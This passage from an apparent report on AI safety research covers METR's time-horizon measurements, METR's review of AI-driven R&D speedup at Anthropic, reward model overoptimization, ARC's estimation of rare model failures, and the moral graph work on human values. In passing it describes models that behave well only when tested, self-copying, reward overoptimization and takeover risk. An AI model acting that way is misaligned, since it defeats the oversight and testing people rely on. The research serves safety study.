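Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, an increase from one hour to two counts the same as an increase from eight to sixteen.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so its chance is 23%. For an 80% chance, the task has to be about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 48 minutes long.

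A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

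In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of a little under an hour.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, models were improving faster than METR could make tasks to test them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

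Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, concluded that the forecast was much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the results provide little evidence of where it would start to fail. In May, METR added a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

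Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), including Barnes, presented new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new collection of tasks has much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling rate that Kwa and colleagues found.

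METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment, which is harder to score automatically. METR researchers graded new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish.

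### Objections to the chart

Many critics say that METR's tasks are too tidy. Each comes with complete instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people, unstated goals and years of background knowledge. METR agrees that this limits what its results show. It compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

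New data from the companies makes the objection more pressing. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this internal data with horizons projected from METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw internally and 41 times as long as those Google saw. But the projections are other people's extrapolations from a separate index of AI ability, so the extrapolation could explain part of the gap. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If that continues, it will be a bigger problem for forecasts than a constant gap, which would only delay the date at which models reach a given level.

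The human timings are also less solid than they look on the chart. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR lacked valid timings for 29% of its 228 earlier tasks and used experts' figures instead. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

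*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which remains untested, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

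*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. It estimates that the horizons double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own figure. The trend is therefore better supported than any single horizon, at least for tasks like METR's.

People often ask METR for time horizons at 99% reliability. METR replies that measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. A company that wants to replace a worker needs an agent that rarely fails, but for someone worried about a model stealing money or copying itself, a 50% success rate is already alarming.

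*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for being too slow to build tasks lasting 16 hours to five days, and for not testing models inside popular coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. METR lists both tools among the setups it can choose from when preparing a test. The new tasks partly address the complaint about slowness, but they arrived six months after METR's own warning about its chart.

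### Checking Anthropic's claims

METR also reviews what companies report about the risks of their models. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge such things.

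Later that year METR investigated for itself how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

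They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

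METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it within the next year.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The index also has the same weakness as time horizons, since it mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on such tasks without their ability to choose research directions improving nearly as quickly.

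The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written in the public version of the report, released in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

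Without METR, the public would probably not have learned this. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and describe some of it in general terms. Outsiders can't check how METR weighed that evidence, and METR says much of it could be read in more than one way.

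People still relied on the result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027, and named METR's assessment as the biggest reason.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. Other AI companies have also given it free use of theirs. Companies limit METR's independence more by deciding what it may see and publish. Anthropic did not give it unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR can criticize a company's conclusions, as it did in May, but it needs that company's permission to do the next review.

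## Jacob Hilton and Ryan Lowe: the Alignment Research Center and the Meaning Alignment Institute

Jacob Hilton and Ryan Lowe both helped write the InstructGPT paper, then went on to problems that human ratings of a model's answers can't settle. Hilton has spent most of his time since leaving OpenAI on failures that would not show up in the tasks METR gives a model, either because they are too rare or because the model behaves well whenever someone is checking. Lowe works on what AI systems should aim for.

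### Optimizing too hard

If RLHF pushes a language model too hard toward high scores from the reward model, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect.

Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimized against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

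The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold reward followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly as n increases. α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

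| Answers to choose from (n) | d (approximate) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Picking the best of 22,000 answers brings no more improvement than picking the best of six, even though the smaller reward model gives the winner a much higher score. With about 24 million answers, the improvement would disappear.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They found a similar rise and fall for reinforcement learning, with log d in place of the formula's second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance.

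Since 2019, OpenAI had used a penalty to keep a model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

A gold reward model is more consistent than people, and it can't reveal mistakes that most people share. So the exact numbers don't carry over to human raters, but other researchers have found the same general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, found that the amount of useful optimization grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double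 it, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

### The freedom to criticize OpenAI

Hilton left OpenAI in early 2023. In a May 2024 thread on X, he wrote that he had signed an agreement not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed, only because he would otherwise have lost his vested equity. OpenAI had just released him from it, after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the practice. Hilton argued that many former employees would still be afraid to speak because OpenAI could stop them from selling their shares. He asked the company for a legally enforceable promise to treat them all equally.

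The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hilton and Ziegler both signed it, as did Carroll Wainwright, another author of InstructGPT. The letter points out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks from AI involve nothing illegal. It asks AI companies to do four things:

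- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening people's equity over it.
- Set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- Let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

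Barnes, Irving and Lowe are not among the named signers, but six people signed anonymously.

In April 2025, Hilton and 11 other former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The former employees argued that this would violate OpenAI's mission, and that the company had cited the nonprofit's control when recruiting people like them. Wainwright signed again, as did Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on the 2019 and 2020 RLHF papers and InstructGPT, but the other four people covered in this report did not.

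The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The brief's effect is hard to judge because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the plan. In September 2026 the foundation added Christiano to its board, as Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He also joined the committee that oversees safety across the company.

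### Why ARC looks inside models

In April 2024 Christiano left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Hilton took over as executive director. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, probably around the middle of the year, since his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, uses GPT-5.6 as its example of a current model. Hilton stayed at ARC as vice president of research.

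ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Running the model on many inputs and counting the failures can miss rare ones. If the model fails once in a billion inputs, a million test runs will almost certainly find no failures, but a product with a billion users could fail every day. A capable model might also recognize a test and behave well until the test is over.

The Alignment Research Center's alternative is to work out the failure rate from the model's internal structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating that by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately,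 with about three million runs in total.

Real models are far messier than this. ARC expects that a full explanation of one could be as long as the model and just as unreadable, so it wants an algorithm, not a person, to use the explanation. Most other research on the insides of neural networks aims for explanations people can understand.

### Estimating rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this kind of estimation on three small language models. They fed the models random strings, such as hexadecimal digits or jumbled English words, and asked how often a model would predict a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. They chose tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only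 65,536 runs, so simple counting would almost always have given zero.

They compared two families of methods:

- **Importance sampling** changes the inputs so that the rare output comes up more often, and then corrects for the change. If the new procedure makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each hit on that input counts as only a thousandth of a hit.
- **Activation extrapolation** runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values, and uses that distribution to estimate events too rare to observe. One version splits each internal state into two parts that it treats as independent, then pairs every version of one part with every version of the other. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

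Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation, and both did better than simple counting. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because it could in principle detect a danger without finding an example of it. Importance sampling has to find an input that produces the bad output, and if it finds none, its estimate is zero. It therefore fails in the same cases as adversarial training of the kind Ziegler did at Redwood.

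Other researchers have continued with language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last.

### Beating random sampling

ARC itself moved to simpler networks and a stricter goal. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for any type of neural network, some method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method may use a short explanation of the particular network, but it has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this word, but it roughly means that the method can't rely on unchecked inputs behaving like checked ones.

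By late 2025, ARC had methods that could compete with sampling on a few mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logic formula is true. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Hilton and Christiano were the senior authors. The networks had random weights, as a network does before training, and the method never runs them on a single input:

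1. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs, which are independent random numbers from a bell curve.
2. It calculates how the first layer changes their averages, variances and correlations. It can also track higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that measure how far the values have moved from a bell curve.
3. It repeats the calculation for each layer and reads off the average output at the end.

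Wu and colleagues proved that, for high accuracy on sufficiently wide networks, the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as N random samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Sampling is nearly useless for probabilities that small.

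The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because the researchers put little effort into making it run fast on real hardware. They also used the method's estimates to train a small network, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

### Whether it will scale

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, but training creates structure that the simple statistics don't capture, and ARC doesn't yet know how to track it. ARC hopes to watch the network throughout training and update the explanation each time the weights change.

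ARC's methods still break down even on random networks as the networks get deeper, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contest entrants tried to improve on those methods, using networks that initially had eight hidden layers. Prizes totaled $150,000, and entries for the final phase closed on October 17, 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

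Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes a set of tiny ones, including some that find the second-largest number in a list. ARC more or less understands one with 32 parameters that handles lists of three numbers. Another has 432 parameters, compared with trillions in the largest language models, and handles lists of ten with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do, but couldn't use that to estimate its accuracy well. They would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random sampling on this network.

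Christiano thinks everything a neural network does very likely has a good explanation, but that finding the explanation is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He estimates a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the work better than people.

He is trying anyway because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he thinks ARC has the most promising single backup plan. He guesses that its work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. The 432-parameter network seems like a fair test, because if ARC can't explain it with much more effort and help from AI, ARC has little reason to expect success with a large language model.

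Other parts of the plan barely exist. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that he can't begin to explain how ARC would detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons. He also says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is deciding what a model should be aligned to, which matters because even a perfect estimate of how often a model will do something bad is only useful if somebody has defined "bad".

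### Building a moral graph

Lowe has worked on that question since leaving OpenAI. InstructGPT learned from people's preferences between answers, but those preferences don't reveal their reasons. Two people may pick the same answer for opposite reasons, or disagree about an answer while caring about the same things.

At the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit, Lowe, Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord developed a way to ask people about their values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes the process:

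1. A participant reads a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, and discusses with an AI interviewer how the chatbot should respond. The interviewer keeps asking what matters to the participant in that situation.
2. The AI system summarizes the answer on a values card, which lists what a person with that value would pay attention to.
3. Participants look at pairs of cards for the same situation and judge whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser.

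Each judgment links two cards in a particular situation and points to the wiser one. Together the links form a moral graph. For example, a parent might ask how to handle a teenager who breaks the rules. One card is about setting firm limits, and another is about finding out what the teenager is struggling with. If many participants think moving from the first to the second would make a parent wiser, the second ranks higher for that question. The second card may rank lower for a question about a toddler near a busy road.

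Unlike in a vote, a value that few people start with can still rank highest if others recognize it as wiser than their own.

The researchers tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one from someone considering an abortion. Afterward, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

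These results are encouraging for such contentious questions, but they mostly show that people liked the process. The study did not train a model on the graph, so it can't show that such a model would behave better than one trained with ordinary RLHF. The AI system that conducted the interviews and wrote the cards may also have steered people toward gentle values that hardly anyone would object to, which would make agreement look easier than it is. People who agree that compassion is wise can still disagree about what a compassionate chatbot should tell someone considering an abortion.

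### Full-Stack Alignment

The institute's next major paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), argues that people need to align institutions, such as companies, markets and regulators, along with the AI systems they use. It points out that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm, because the operator's goals may conflict with everyone else's. The moral graph paper had already warned that obedient models could wage wars or create addictive products.

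The paper has more than 30 authors, many of them at universities such as MIT and Oxford, and lists Lowe under the Meaning Alignment Institute. He was first author of a shorter version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, that December (Lowe, Edelman and colleagues, 2025).

The paper mainly argues against treating preferences as values. Someone who scrolls through videos until two in the morning appears in the data to have a strong preference for videos, but the next day they may say they would rather have slept or called a friend. A record of choices mixes what people care about with habit, temptation and a lack of better options. It also leaves out their reasons, so it gives little guidance in new situations. And because it treats each person separately, it handles shared goods badly, such as a trusting neighborhood, which nobody can create through their own choices alone.

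Written principles have a different weakness in that almost any behavior could satisfy an instruction as vague as "be helpful". Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which represent values in enough detail for an AI system to tell a lasting value from a passing want and to apply it in unfamiliar cases. They suggest using these models in AI agents that negotiate for people, economic systems that reward more than engagement, and democratic regulation.

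This approach could be paternalistic, because if a person's choices don't settle what they value, someone else might claim to know better. Edelman and colleagues say their approach doesn't impose any particular vision of a good life, and the moral graph does let people state their own values and judge which are wiser. But the designers still decide what counts as a value and how to ask about it, and those decisions can affect the result.

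An economist might also object that preferences can already include the values the paper describes. A person can prefer to be someone who goes to bed on time. On this view, the problem is that companies measure clicks instead of asking people what they prefer. The objection has some merit, but a company that asked people what they wanted to become, and why, would collect much the same information as a values card.

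Changing the institutions is the hardest part of the proposal. A company that makes money from late-night scrolling probably already knows that its users regret it, so better information about their values won't give it a reason to stop. Lowe's earlier work on RLHF spread quickly because it made a product that customers preferred, but a system that sometimes gives people less of what they click on lacks that advantage.
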